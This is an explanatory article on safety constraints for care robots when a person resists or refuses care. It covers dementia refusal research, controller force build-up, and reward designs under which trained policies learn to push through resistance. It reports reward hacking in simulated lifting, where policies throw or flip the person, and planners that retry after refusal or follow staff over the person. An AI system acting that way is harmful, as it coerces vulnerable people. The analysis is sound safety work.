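# Safety constraints for care robots when the person resists

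## Care robots and people who resist care

A care robot is a robot that touches or moves a person's body to help with daily care such as dressing, feeding, washing or lifting. Most carry out a routine, meaning a fixed or learned sequence of movements with a defined end state. Suppose one is dressing a woman with dementia. It draws a cardigan sleeve up her arm towards the shoulder, and when the sleeve reaches her elbow, she pulls her arm back.

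When a woman's arm pushes against a robot that is helping her into a cardigan, she may be cold, her shoulder may hurt, she may not know what the robot is doing, or she may not want the cardigan. She may also want it, and her muscles may have tightened by reflex when the robot moved her arm. The robot's gripper detects much the same opposing force in each case. Resistance is any movement or force by the person that opposes the robot's action, whatever its cause. Refusal is resistance or speech by which the person expresses that they do not want the care, whether or not they have the legal capacity to decide. A robot built to finish its routine can treat either one as a disturbance and push through it.

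### What care robots do in late 2026

Care robots that touch people are less common than talk of robot carers suggests. In Japan, 66.7% of residential facilities use a bed sensor every day and only 9.1% use a transfer aid, although transfer aids are better subsidised, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026). Fukuoka Prefecture surveyed its care providers about robots in October and November 2025, with separate questions on machines that help with transfers, walking and bathing. Of the 1,386 providers that replied, 18.6% used care robots and another 8.9% used some or were introducing them, according to the prefecture's *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*. Only about one in six providers replied, and those with robots probably had more reason to reply.

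South Korean figures are lower still. *돌봄로봇 도입률 낮은데…현장 "다지털 돌봄서비스 필요"* (황, June 2026) reports a survey by the Korean Women's Development Institute that found digital care technology, including robots, in 11.0% of residential facilities and 3.3% of home-care providers. More than half of the care workers wanted it. Their most common reason was relief from physical strain (66.4%), while 31.8% cited the safety of the person in their care.

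The machines closest to everyday use do one job each. *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled*, in The Korea Times, describes a September 2026 showcase in Seoul where developers presented a portable feeding unit, a device that processes excretion, a convertible shower chair for bedridden people and a sliding transfer system for small homes. The article gives no figures on how many are in use. Chinese care homes and community centres are piloting transfer devices. Some developers prefer robots that don't touch the person at all. In *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은*, 서 (2026) describes watching a Japanese robot shake out a T-shirt, and its makers said they were targeting work that care staff need not do in person.

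Single-purpose devices differ considerably in how easily a person can refuse them. A feeding arm that stops the spoon short of the lips leaves the final movement to the person, who can turn away. Someone already hanging in a sling or with one arm in a sleeve has no such option.

Robots that would take over a whole care task are mostly prototypes or announcements. In August 2026, at a competition inside a Beijing retirement community, a two-armed robot lifted a grown man from a bed and set him on a chair. It can carry up to 90 kg, but its maker told 北京日报, in *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026), that it was still in prototype development and had previously been tested only in the laboratory. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the humanoid AIREC moved a 15 kg mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human help. The boldest claims come from ZuoWei Technology's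 launch announcement, *ZUOWEI Unveils Humanoid Care Robots to Address Global Aging Challenges* (2026), which presents two humanoids, Tianshu and Tianji, as able to support bathing, toileting, feeding and moving about. 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) adds dressing to the list. Neither gives results from use with residents. The example of the woman and her cardigan therefore describes the industry's near future more than its present.

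Lifting robots have the longest history. Between 2006 and 2015, a series of Japanese machines, including RI-MAN and RIBA, made the first robotic transfers of people from bed to chair. Miller and colleagues report that the robots followed a predefined path while a caregiver lifted the person's legs and made fine adjustments. Whether or not anyone had planned it, the caregiver was also in a position to notice if the person winced. A fully autonomous robot would work without a caregiver there to help or to notice such signs.

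### Refusal of care

Nurses have studied refusals of care for decades, in settings without robots. Backhouse's *Understanding and reducing refusals of personal care in dementia* adopts a definition from Spigelmyer, Hupcey and Kitko, who describe refusals as "deliberate acts invoked from the caregiving encounter". These acts may be verbal or physical. They are meaningful responses to what the person perceives, such as a threat, and they communicate a need or a rejection. Refusal differs from general agitation in that it happens only while somebody is giving care or trying to.

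Some people dislike the word because it implies a deliberate act, and a person who does not understand what a carer intends may be reacting more than deciding. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* (Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) discusses this difficulty. Older terms such as "resistiveness" and "noncompliance" have the opposite fault of making the behaviour sound like a symptom or a breach of discipline.

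A standard observation scale lists thirteen forms of resistance to care: turning away, pulling away, pushing away, pushing and pulling, grabbing an object, grabbing a person, adducting (drawing a limb in against the body), hitting or kicking, saying no, crying, threatening, screaming and clenching the mouth. Observers rate the duration and intensity of each. Only a few would register as a force on a robot's gripper. For example, a woman who cries or holds on to the bed rail with her free hand while a robot dresses her may not pull on the sleeve at all.

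Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Nurturing Attentiveness*, applied the scale to video of 14 people with advanced dementia receiving care from relatives or care-home staff. They divided about three hours of recording into 44 five-minute sections and found refusals in 32% of them. The most common form of refusal was pushing away in family homes and saying no in care homes. The figure probably understates how often people refuse the tasks robot makers have in mind, because the carers chose activities they thought the person would not mind having filmed, and the researchers recorded no bathing or toileting.

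Other estimates vary with the people counted and the period covered. Backhouse's review reports three from the United States: 12% of people in residential care in any one week, and 17% and 28% of nursing-home residents in two other studies. Rates are higher among people with advanced dementia, and the largest British figure comes from that group.

That figure comes from *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2022), a study of 130 pairs in England between 2019 and 2021. Each pair was a person with advanced dementia and the carer who regularly helped them. The carer was a relative in 106 pairs and a member of care-home staff in 24. Carers reported which of 13 refusal behaviours had occurred in the past month. At least one had occurred in 88 of the 129 pairs with usable answers (68%), and those 88 pairs averaged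 a little over four behaviours.

The researchers also found that people who could do less for themselves refused more, as did people who were more agitated. A score ten points lower on a 54-point scale of daily abilities went with roughly one more refusal behaviour, and so did a score ten points higher on an agitation scale. The link with agitation is partly due to the scale itself, which counts refusal behaviours such as pushing and biting. The link with daily abilities matters more for robots, because the people who need the most physical help, and whom a care robot would handle most, are also the most likely to refuse it.

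Contrary to expectation, care-home staff met about as much refusal as relatives did, and carers with dementia training met about as much as carers without it. The researchers conclude that current training either has no effect on refusals or is not put into practice as intended. The comparison between settings is imprecise because it includes only 24 care-home pairs (the data fit anything from about one and a half fewer refusal behaviours to nearly two more), and a survey at a single point in time cannot distinguish cause from effect. Still, the results cast doubt on the hope that professional technique alone can eliminate refusal, whether a nurse or a program uses it.

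Known causes of resistance include pain, hunger, thirst, a cold room, noise, poor light, embarrassment, depression and delusions. People refuse care because they do not recognise the carer or cannot tell what the carer means to do. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, a review of technology in dementia care, suggests that impaired understanding may be the fundamental reason. Carers also provoke refusal by being abrupt, loud or hurried, or by using "elderspeak", the sing-song, simplified talk that some use with older people. A robot with a fixed pace and a cheerful recorded voice could provoke refusal in several of these ways at once.

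*How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) is a realist synthesis, a type of review that examines how a measure works, for whom and under what conditions. It draws on 71 sources from 22 countries and on interviews with 15 people, including family carers, care staff and people with dementia. It presents eight theories about what makes people accept care. The overarching theory is that people are more likely to accept help when they trust the caregiver and feel safe. The other seven contribute to it and concern a sense of control, a positive connection, care that feels manageable, working together, engagement with the activity (or with something else), comfort, and having one's needs known and met.

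The sense of control had support from 44 sources and all 15 interviews. Carers give the person this sense by saying what they are doing at each step, so that the person can assent or refuse, and by stopping when asked. The interviewees disagreed on some points. One husband held that a person with dementia cannot be given choices once the disease has gone far enough, and a home-care worker argued for speed with someone who will allow only one attempt. The evidence is weaker than the number of sources suggests, since the reviewers rated only six of them high for rigour, and the theories come without estimates of how much refusal each strategy prevents. The theories also describe trust in a human being, and the synthesis does not address whether a person with dementia can come to trust a pair of mechanical arms in the same way.

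Experienced carers often leave when a person refuses care. In the interview study with 32 carers, a care assistant recalled a man who sat wet in his chair and would not have let anyone change him "without extreme violence". The staff left him, though they were unhappy about it, and later it was fine. But neither carers nor robots can assume that stopping is harmless, because urine breaks down skin and poor hygiene leads to infections. Human carers also sometimes proceed against a person's will. *Trust-building interventions to home-dwelling persons with dementia who resist care* cites a figure of 52% for involuntary treatment in this group, as reported by Belgian home nurses.

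### Resistance without dementia, and without refusal

People without dementia also resist care. An adult with a clear mind and a paralysed arm can refuse a wash. Small children resist medical procedures, and *Resistive expressions in preschool children during peripheral vein cannulation in hospitals* classifies their behaviour during needle insertion as protest, escape or endurance. A robot that detects resistance only through opposing force could miss endurance, because a person who puts up with a procedure may not push or pull against it.

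A person's body can also resist a movement that the person does not mind. Care recipients with motor impairments may have spasms or tremors. In people with dementia, the most common cause is paratonia, an involuntary stiffening when someone else moves a limb. *A Randomized, Placebo Controlled Pilot Trial of Botulinum Toxin for Paratonic Rigidity* gives prevalence estimates ranging from 5% of people with mild impairment to 100% of those with advanced dementia. *Passive movement therapy in patients with moderate to severe paratonia* estimates that it affects about 80% of nursing-home patients with dementia. Paratonia makes washing, dressing and feeding harder regardless of what the person wants.

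Moving a person's arm faster can increase involuntary resistance. *EMG-assessed paratonia* reports recordings of electrical activity in healthy people's arm muscles while someone else moved the arm. The muscles responded more to fast movement than to slow, and more to continuous movement than to movement with pauses. Patients show the same pattern, but in healthy people the response is usually too faint for a clinician to feel. A robot that pulls a sleeve up quickly and without pausing may therefore cause some of the resistance it meets. Activity was also stronger in muscles that the movement was shortening, where it assists the movement, so an arm that seems to go willingly into the sleeve may also be moving by reflex.

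Reflex and distress can also occur together. *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* (Lagerlund, Thunborg and Sandborgh, 2022) describes a woman of 83 with moderate paratonia whose whole body tensed when carers rolled her from side to side to fit a lifting sling. She cried out, and the carers felt that she was struggling against them. She scored zero on the thirteen-item refusal scale and zero for pain, but the researchers rated her discomfort as high, so the zero for refusal was not evidence that all was well. They suspected that sudden changes of position, for which nobody had prepared her, contributed to both her unease and her stiffness. A second woman was also hard to move. She was strong enough to sit down on the toilet but gripped the handles and walked away, which was scored as resistiveness on the scale.

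### Controller, policy and planner

Three layers of software determine how the robot responds when the woman pulls away. The lowest, the controller, compares the robot arm's actual position with its intended one many times a second and drives the motors to close the gap. When the woman draws her arm back, the fabric drags the gripper off its path and the gap widens. A controller with no other instruction then pulls harder. Its calculation doesn't represent the person, so it would respond the same way if a button caught on the bed rail.

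The robot may also use a policy, a learned rule that maps what it senses to what it does next. In the simulations of Miller and colleagues, the policy issues small changes to the joint positions 30 times a second, and a simpler controller underneath carries them out. Developers who use reinforcement learning train such a policy to maximise a reward, a number that rises as the task goes well. If the reward rises as the sleeve nears the shoulder and does not fall when the person pulls her arm away, training will favour whatever gets the sleeve on. The robot could then learn to override her resistance, by following her arm as it retreats or holding on until the pull weakens, without anyone programming it to do so.

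The planner decides which task to do and in what steps. It is often a language model, and in ZuoWei's pair of humanoids, Tianshu serves as the "intelligent decision-making hub". A planner can fail even when the robot uses no excess force. When the woman says no, the robot might let go, assure her that it will only take a moment and start on the other sleeve. Or it might record the cardigan as an unfinished task and come back every five minutes until she gives in. Good carers also leave and return later, but they ask her again before they try.

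Fixing one layer of a care robot's control system does not fix the others. If a soft controller runs under a policy that keeps retrying the task, the robot tugs gently for a long time. A force limit can halt the arm, but the person gets only a pause if the planner then restarts the routine. Even a planner that correctly detects the person's refusal helps little if the arm cannot let go of the sleeve.

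## How controllers and trained policies answer resistance with more force

### The spring law

Robots that work in contact with people or objects often use impedance control, a method that makes the arm behave like a spring and damper around a target position. The spring follows one short law:

F = K(target − actual)

F is the force the robot applies, and K is the spring's stiffness in newtons per metre. The term in brackets is the gap between the gripper's target and actual positions. The damper adds a force that depends on speed, but this force is small in slow movements such as dressing.

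Suppose the robot dressing the woman in her cardigan has a stiffness of 300 N/m and moves its target up her arm at 5 cm per second. (These numbers are illustrative, and a real robot's could differ a good deal.) She clamps her arm to her side and the sleeve stops, but the target keeps moving. Each second, the gap grows by 5 cm and the pull by 15 N, roughly the weight of a large bottle of water. The pull reaches 18 N after 1.2 seconds and 30 N after 2 seconds. If she draws her arm back at 5 cm per second, the gap grows twice as fast and the pull reaches 30 N within one second.

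A softer spring delays the rise in force but doesn't prevent it. At 100 N/m, the pull takes 3.6 seconds to reach 18 N, which gives the woman or a carer more time to react. Softness can also make a task harder. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot plugging a component into a circuit board, where a very stiff controller may bend the pins but a very soft one has trouble moving the component into position quickly. A dressing robot has a similar problem with a tight sleeve, which takes some force to put on even when the wearer is helping.

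Many controllers also use integral action, which makes the build-up worse by adding up the gap over time and applying an extra force in proportion to the total. Engineers use it because a plain spring stops slightly short of its target when something steady, such as gravity or friction, pulls against it. The growing total eventually closes that gap. But an arm held still inside a sleeve produces the same signal as friction. With an integral gain of 100 N per metre-second (again illustrative), the woman feels 40 N after 2 seconds instead of 30 N. Pausing the target then doesn't stop the build-up, because the 10 cm gap remains and the integral term adds another 10 N every second. If she then relaxes her arm, the accumulated force remains and may jerk the sleeve forward. Control engineers call this windup and usually limit the total, but a limit chosen to protect the motor may be far too high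 to protect her shoulder.

Tying the target to the gripper's actual position works better. Learned policies often command small steps, such as one centimetre further towards the shoulder. If the controller adds each step to the previous target, the target keeps moving ahead while the sleeve stands still, and the force climbs as before. If it adds each step to the gripper's measured position, the target is never more than a centimetre ahead, and a spring of 300 N/m never pulls with more than 3 N.

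Several recent systems limit how hard the arm pulls towards its target by limiting the gap between the target and the arm's measured position. *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Liu, Solak and Ajoudani, 2026) keeps the target within a fixed distance of the measured position, so the spring force cannot exceed the stiffness multiplied by that distance. The controller in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) clips the gap before multiplying it by the stiffness, because lowering the stiffness would make the robot less accurate. The policy in that system sends ten targets a second to a controller that runs a thousand times a second, so the arm can pull towards an outdated target for a hundred cycles. Clipping the gap limits the spring force during those cycles.

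*CHIP* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) moves the target part of the way back towards the arm at every update. *GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) caps the driving force at a value the user can set between 5 N and 15 N. On the real robot, the force sometimes overshot the cap by 1 to 3 N.

The table shows how these choices would affect the woman's arm if she held it still while the target advanced at 5 cm per second.

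| Controller (illustrative) | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring of 300 N/m | 15 N | 30 N | 60 N |
| Spring of 100 N/m | 5 N | 10 N | 20 N |
| Spring of 300 N/m with integral action | 17.5 N | 40 N | 100 N |
| Spring of 300 N/m, target at most 3 cm ahead | 9 N | 9 N | 9 N |

Even in the last row, she feels a steady pull for as long as the routine runs. The sleeve gives way when she draws her arm back, then comes forward again when she relaxes. Engineers generally want a robot to behave this way. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *CompliantBot* that humanoid controllers need to yield to outside forces and still be able to resume the original task. That works if she has bumped the robot with her elbow, but if she has refused the cardigan, the robot is trying again without asking her.

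Some care tasks also need far more than a few newtons. A robot that helps someone to stand has to bear part of their weight, and Lu and colleagues note that this needs a higher force cap than a hug. A lifting robot has to carry the whole person, so its designers cannot make it safe just by making it weak.

### When pushing pays

Whether a trained policy learns to overcome resistance depends largely on its reward. A simple reward for dressing might be

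r = progress − λ × (force above a limit)

where progress measures how far the sleeve has moved up the arm and λ (lambda) sets the cost of each newton above the limit. Suppose the woman has bent her arm and the sleeve has stopped at her elbow. Pulling it past the elbow would earn 0.10 in progress and take 15 N more than the limit. If λ is 0.005 per newton, the penalty is 0.005 × 15 = 0.075. Pulling then earns 0.025 more than waiting, so training will favour it. With these numbers, pulling pays as long as the excess stays below 20 N. Doubling λ raises the penalty to 0.15, and waiting becomes the better choice.

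A very high λ, however, penalises firm contact so heavily that the policy may learn to keep away from the person, and a robot can't put a sleeve on someone without touching them. Lu and colleagues penalise unsafe forces only when they exceed the cap by more than 10 N, because a stricter rule would make the policy too cautious.

The result also depends on how often the robot receives the reward. Suppose the pull lasts three time steps, with 15 N of excess force in each, and the total penalty is 0.225. If the robot receives 0.10 once, when the sleeve passes the elbow, the penalty exceeds the reward. If it receives 0.10 at every step for which the sleeve stays past the elbow, and 40 steps remain, it collects 4.0, which far exceeds the penalty for a short, hard pull early in the routine.

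At least one real dressing reward works in this second way. In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in simulation and tested it on 17 people in 510 trials, and the sleeve covered 86% of the arm on average. Once the sleeve is on the forearm, the main part of the reward at each step is the length of arm covered so far. Distance along the upper arm counts five times as much, to encourage the policy to turn at the elbow, so the form of the reward favours getting past the elbow early. The force penalty is 0.001 for each unit above a limit, but the simulator's units do not correspond to real newtons, so nobody can calculate from this how hard the policy could pull on a human arm before the penalty outweighed the reward. The simulated arms also kept still, so the training never included a person pulling away.

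Miller and colleagues saw a policy exploit a reward of this kind in their study of robotic lifting. When they rewarded accurate placement at every step, the policy rushed to the wheelchair, which let it collect the reward for longer, and placed the simulated person less accurately. They then rewarded only the change in accuracy from one step to the next. These changes add up to the net improvement however long the robot takes, so hurrying no longer increases the total reward.

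A force penalty has another weakness that changing the timing does not fix. It does not penalize force below the limit, so a policy could pull just under the limit until the woman's muscles tire. If she says no without pulling, neither term in the reward changes.

### Training with random pushes

Developers often make policies robust through perturbation training, in which they push the simulated robot, or whatever it is holding, at random moments. If the reward still depends on completing the original motion, the policy that completes it despite the pushes gets the highest reward.

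Chen and colleagues distinguish this approach from a second line of research, which trains robots to give way. They explain that ordinary motion-tracking policies tend to be stiff because they are trained to aggressively correct every departure from the planned motion, so unexpected contact produces large forces. Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation in *SoftMimic* and call the resulting behaviour unsafe.

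Lu and colleagues measured the difference on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, by pressing a hand-held force gauge against its wrist to move the arm. The peak force was 51.14 N under a policy trained with pushes of up to 30 N, and 24.59 N under one trained without pushes. The compliant policy, capped at 10 N, gave way at around that force. With the two stiffer policies, the robot's torso shifted instead of its arm, and the robot often lost its balance.

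The two stiff policies ranked in the opposite order in a simulated test, where an outside force pulled on the robot to break a hug, as a person breaking free would. The robot's hand exerted more than 20 N under the policy trained without pushes, a little over 13 N under the one trained with them, and about 10 N under the compliant one. Practising against pushes therefore does not always make a robot stiffer, but the compliant policy produced the least force in both tests.

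Pushes can also teach a robot to yield, if the developer changes what counts as success. Chen and colleagues push the simulated robot's hands with up to 40 N for one to three seconds at a time. Suppose a hand should behave like a spring of 100 N/m, so that a 10 N push moves it 10 cm. Earlier methods moved the rewarded position 10 cm in the direction of the push. Chen and colleagues leave the rewarded position alone and give the policy a goal 10 cm from it, in the direction opposite the push. The policy is rewarded when the hand ends up 10 cm from that goal in the direction of the push, as it would if held by a spring.

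The method also helped pairs of robots grasp a box or ball together and lift it. Over five attempts at each of four objects, they succeeded 80% of the time with the compliant policy, 40% with a policy trained without pushes and 5% with a stiff policy trained to resist pushes. The stiff robots pressed so hard against each other through the object that it became unstable as soon as they touched it.

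A random push is a poor model of refusal because it comes and goes whatever the robot does. A person who wants the robot to stop is pushing because of what it is doing, and will probably stop pushing if it lets go. A policy trained only on random pushes has had no opportunity to learn that letting go can end a push.

### Lifting and the tighter hold

In their lifting study, Miller and colleagues applied random pushes to a simulated person during the transfer from bed to wheelchair. The robot, AIREC, has 35 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). The simulated person was 155 cm tall and weighed between 11 and 33 kg.

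The researchers first trained a baseline policy five times from different random starting points, using a transport reward that measured only the person's distance from the goal. When the wheelchair was far away and behind an obstacle, one policy carried the person upside down by the ankles, two launched the person into the air, one flipped the person through a full circle, and only one succeeded. When the wheelchair was close, the policies typically threw the person, dropped them into the robot's other hand, or lifted them by the head or a single thigh. The software was working as designed, because each of these methods could bring the person closer to the chair and the transport reward measured nothing else.

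To prevent this, the researchers changed the reward so that the policy was rewarded for moving the person only while its hands and forearms stayed close to chosen points on the person's body. The reward fell away at around 30 cm. They also gave the policy a rough path to follow. All five policies then carried the person in much the same way.

The gate removes the incentive to throw someone but creates an incentive to hold on. If the robot takes its arms away during the journey, its transport reward falls almost to zero. If the person drops below a certain height, the training episode ends. The robot earns a further reward for returning to its resting posture, but only once the person is in the wheelchair, so the policy has no incentive to let go before then.

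The pushes were added next, with a one-in-ten chance at each time step of a random force of 300 to 500 N on the person's chest. These are violent jolts, given that the simulated bodies weigh only about 108 to 324 N. The policy still completed the transfer, but the robot now held the person closer to its torso. It wrapped its left hand over the person's left shoulder instead of resting it in the middle of the back, and brought its right hand much closer to the chest. The reward had no term for a tighter hold, but training presumably produced one because a loosely held person was more likely to slip out of the robot's arms.

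The reward did not penalize squeezing the person either. The task reward, given in Appendix C of the paper, combines accurate placement, return to the resting posture and bonuses for success, minus a penalty for instability to stop the robot from tipping over. The remaining terms reward closeness to the person and progress along the path. The researchers did choose the contact points with comfort in mind and limited each joint's torque to what its motor can deliver, but neither measure sets a safe limit on the pressure against the person's ribs.

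Some policies readily used force against the wheelchair because nothing penalized it. The chair was fixed in place in the simulation, and these policies pushed hard against it to help with the placement. A real chair would have tipped over. The researchers solved this by enlarging the chair's simulated collision boundary, so that the robot learned to stay clear of it. They could not do the same for the person, whom the robot has to touch.

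The physical demonstration was much more limited than the simulation. The researchers recorded movements from the trained policy and replayed them on AIREC at a third of the original speed. The replay was open-loop, so the robot repeated a fixed sequence and the policy did not react to anything that happened. The researchers also loosely wrapped the 15 kg mannequin's wrists and knees together to simplify the task. The same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and AIREC's own safety limits on torque and joint error frequently stopped the robot while it was lowering the mannequin. Miller and colleagues say the demonstration shows that the movement is physically possible, but that it is not a full test of the policy on hardware. They report the tighter hold only from simulation, so nobody has yet measured how hard it would press on a body.

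They name strength and safety as the two barriers to lifting real people. Holding a 50 kg person would require about 375 newton-metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's motors are rated for 220. They regard safety as the more fundamental problem because stronger motors already exist, whereas a typical neural-network policy comes with no guarantee that a small change in the situation won't produce a dangerous action. They consider touch sensing over the robot's whole body imperative for future versions. They recommend compliant, force-limited control, citing Lu and colleagues and Margolis and colleagues.

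There is a good case for the tighter hold. Miller and colleagues added the pushes to imitate spasms and tremors, and a person who jerks during a lift could fall if the robot did not grip more firmly. People can also slip when they keep still. When an expert operator tried to lift the mannequin by remote control, it slid under its own weight faster than the operator could respond.

But suppose the woman in the robot's arms is pushing because she wants to be put down. The robot pulls her closer and carries on to the wheelchair, so pushing has made it harder for her to get free. This is restraint in the ordinary sense of the word, because the robot is using force to hold someone who is trying to get away. The paper discusses spasms and tremors but never mentions refusal, and the policy's training gives it no reason to respond to refusal differently.

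A robot carrying someone who resists must hold her securely for the first few seconds, even if she has refused the transfer, because dropping her would be worse than holding her. After a spasm it can continue to the wheelchair, but after a refusal it should lower her onto the nearest safe surface, often the bed she has just left, and release her. The policy could not have learned to do this, since every training episode rewarded the same destination. A developer could add episodes in which the simulated person pushes steadily away from the robot and stops when it turns back, and reward the policy for setting the person down. This would make it possible for the policy to learn the right behaviour, although the robot would still have to distinguish a refusal from a spasm.

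### Dressing an arm that moves

The forces in dressing are smaller, and the person usually has their feet on the floor or is sitting down. Until recently, most studies of robotic dressing asked people to hold their arms still, as Wang and colleagues did. Two newer studies let people move while being dressed, but both treat the movement as something the robot should cope with on its way to the shoulder.

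Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, started with a policy trained in simulation on still arms. They tested it on eight people who moved their arms in set ways, then refined it using recordings of those 192 trials. A simulator can calculate exactly how far a sleeve has gone up an arm, but in the real trials the researchers had only camera images. They used a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets pictures and text, to choose which of two images showed the jacket better on the arm. They then trained a reward model on 4,000 of these judgements and 4,000 labels that marked the later of two images from the same trial as better.

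The later-is-better labels are accurate only if the sleeve makes steady progress. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't when the garment catches on the arm, so they did not rely on those labels alone. Both kinds of label still rate a moment as better when more of the jacket is on.

The system uses the robot's force readings to adjust how the policy processes the camera image, which helps it respond to an arm hidden under cloth, and to calculate a penalty in the reward. The penalty rises with the square of the force up to 8 N and then stays flat. After weighting, it is 0.025 at 4 N and 0.1 at 8 N and above. Pulling harder than 8 N therefore adds no penalty, and any gain in progress greater than 0.1 outweighs the penalty at any force.

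In practice the danger is smaller than the formula suggests. The policy was trained on a fixed set of recordings, in which 95% of the forces were no higher than 8 N, and training did not involve trying stronger pulls. The robot also used impedance control, and a trial ended if the force exceeded 18 N, a threshold based on an earlier study. Using the same reward for trial-and-error training would be more dangerous.

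In the main test, 12 people aged 21 to 39 completed 264 trials with two long-sleeved garments. The new policy ran in 168 trials and two older policies ran in the rest. Participants waved, scratched their heads, used a phone or made other movements, some of them improvised. The researchers intended these movements to stand in for tremors, spasticity and changes of posture. With the new policy, the sleeve covered 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm on average, and participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate. The policy received only images and forces, so when participants asked to end a trial, the people running the study had to act on the request.

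The robot did worst when participants lowered their arms, covering only 40% of the upper arm with the sleeve, compared with 73% to 87% for the other movements. The garment hid most of the arm from the camera, and some participants pulled hard enough to drag both the sleeve and the gripper down. Hao and colleagues suggest that such strong pulls were rare in the training recordings, which used wider or stretchier sleeves.

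Of all the movements in the study, this was the closest to pulling away from the robot. The poor result is a fault to correct when the person wants the jacket, but it gives some protection to someone who doesn't. A later version trained on more of these pulls might be better at dressing people against their will.

One older policy in the comparison put more weight on avoiding force. It predicted the force each possible action would cause and rejected any action whose force would exceed a threshold. In a simulated test with moving arms, it covered 37% of the upper arm, while the new policy covered 64%. Hao and colleagues object that keeping force low does not always serve the task. They are right if the person wants to be dressed. But if a comparison is based on how much of the arm is covered, and everyone in it has agreed to wear the garment, it will always favour the more persistent policy.

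In *Dressing in Motion* (September 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues have the robot follow the arm by sight. Their policy learned from 210 demonstrations in which a human operator guided the robot while the person being dressed kept still. During dressing, a second program tracks the bare stretch of arm just ahead of the sleeve. It estimates how far that stretch has moved since the policy last planned the robot's path and shifts the path by the same amount, up to a limit that prevents sudden jumps. If the person moves their arm 5 cm to the left, the sleeve moves left with it and continues towards the shoulder.

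Nine people took part in 252 trials, 36 for each method. They kept still until the sleeve was over the hand and then began to move. The full method covered 88% of the arm on average. Coverage was complete when people waved or moved their arms up and down, from side to side, or back and forth. It fell to 50% when they reached for an object, and the version that did not follow the arm did slightly better on that movement. Following the arm made little difference with a vest or a shirt but raised coverage from 50% to 83% with a windbreaker. These figures are rough because each method had only about six trials per movement.

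The policy receives no force readings, which Sun and colleagues leave as a possible extension. To reduce the risk from contact, they set safety thresholds, including one of 120 N at the robot's tool. The 300 N/m spring in the example would have to pull against a still arm for eight seconds to reach that force.

In normal use the forces should be much lower, because a sleeve that moves with the arm does not build up a large gap. Participants rated this method above the alternatives for comfort and freedom of movement. Someone whose shoulder aches could shift position without stopping the routine or pushing against the robot, which is better than having to hold still.

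The same ability to follow a moving arm could work against a woman who is trying to take her arm out of the sleeve. As she draws it back, the sleeve follows, and the gripper registers little force because the robot has moved with her. A stiff robot would have pulled harder, but that might have triggered a force threshold and stopped the routine. A robot that follows well could dress her without ever reaching the threshold. She might still escape by moving faster than it can follow. When Sun and colleagues varied the size and speed of people's arm swings in another 150 trials, performance began to fall at swings of 80 to 100 cm, repeated about once a second. Many people who need help with dressing could not move that far or that fast.

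## How a language-model planner carries on after a refusal

At half past seven, a care worker tells the robot to get the woman dressed by eight. The instruction contains nothing about sleeves or forces, so the controller and the policy cannot act on it until the planner turns it into steps they can carry out.

### From "get her dressed by eight" to a moving sleeve

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a good example of a current planner. As Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain, it plans tasks of several steps and hands the movement to a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written command into motion. Developers list the robot's abilities as "tools" that the planner can call. The company does not offer it for care work. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses and names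 healthcare among them. But a care robot's planner could work the same way, and the cardigan would then go roughly like this:

1. The planner receives the instruction, the current camera images and the list of tools.
2. It divides the job into steps, such as fetching the cardigan, putting the right sleeve over her hand and pulling the sleeve to her shoulder.
3. It calls a tool for one step, and the policy and controller move the arm.
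4. It estimates from video how far the step has got. ER 2 sorts each frame into one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, and chose the right band 57.4% of the time in the company's tests.
5. If the step is complete, it calls the next one. If not, it adjusts the action or retries the step without restarting the whole job.
6. When no steps remain, it reports that she is dressed.

When a woman pulls her arm back halfway through a sleeve, the planner's sequence has no step for checking whether she still wants the cardigan, although planning this way is sensible for a task like loading a dishwasher.

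### Where her refusal drops out

A physical refusal may never reach the planner. ER 2 accepts text, images, video and audio, but not force readings. Unless a developer has written code to turn the reading into a message, the controller registers a 20 N pull while the planner receives images of a sleeve that has stopped moving. Some planners receive even less. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) studied a widely used harness, the software that connects a language model to a robot arm. With each call, the model received two camera images, the positions of the arm's joints and the instruction. It received no sound, so if a woman clearly said "no", the planner would have no record of it.

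When a refusal does reach the planner, it may appear only as a failed attempt. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes a planning method in which the language model writes code to check whether a task has succeeded. The code returns only "true" or "false", so a check on whether a cardigan sleeve has reached a woman's shoulder would return "false" both when she has refused the cardigan and when the cuff has snagged. The harness in Grover's study allowed three replies: move the joints, declare the task done, or give up because the goal cannot be achieved. None of these fits a refusal, because the robot may still be able to put the cardigan on her.

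The planner can also put somebody else's instruction ahead of the woman's refusal. The harness included the instruction to "work toward the user's goal", and in a care home the user is often a member of staff or a relative. The planner then treats the woman as part of the scene, like the chair, rather than as the user.

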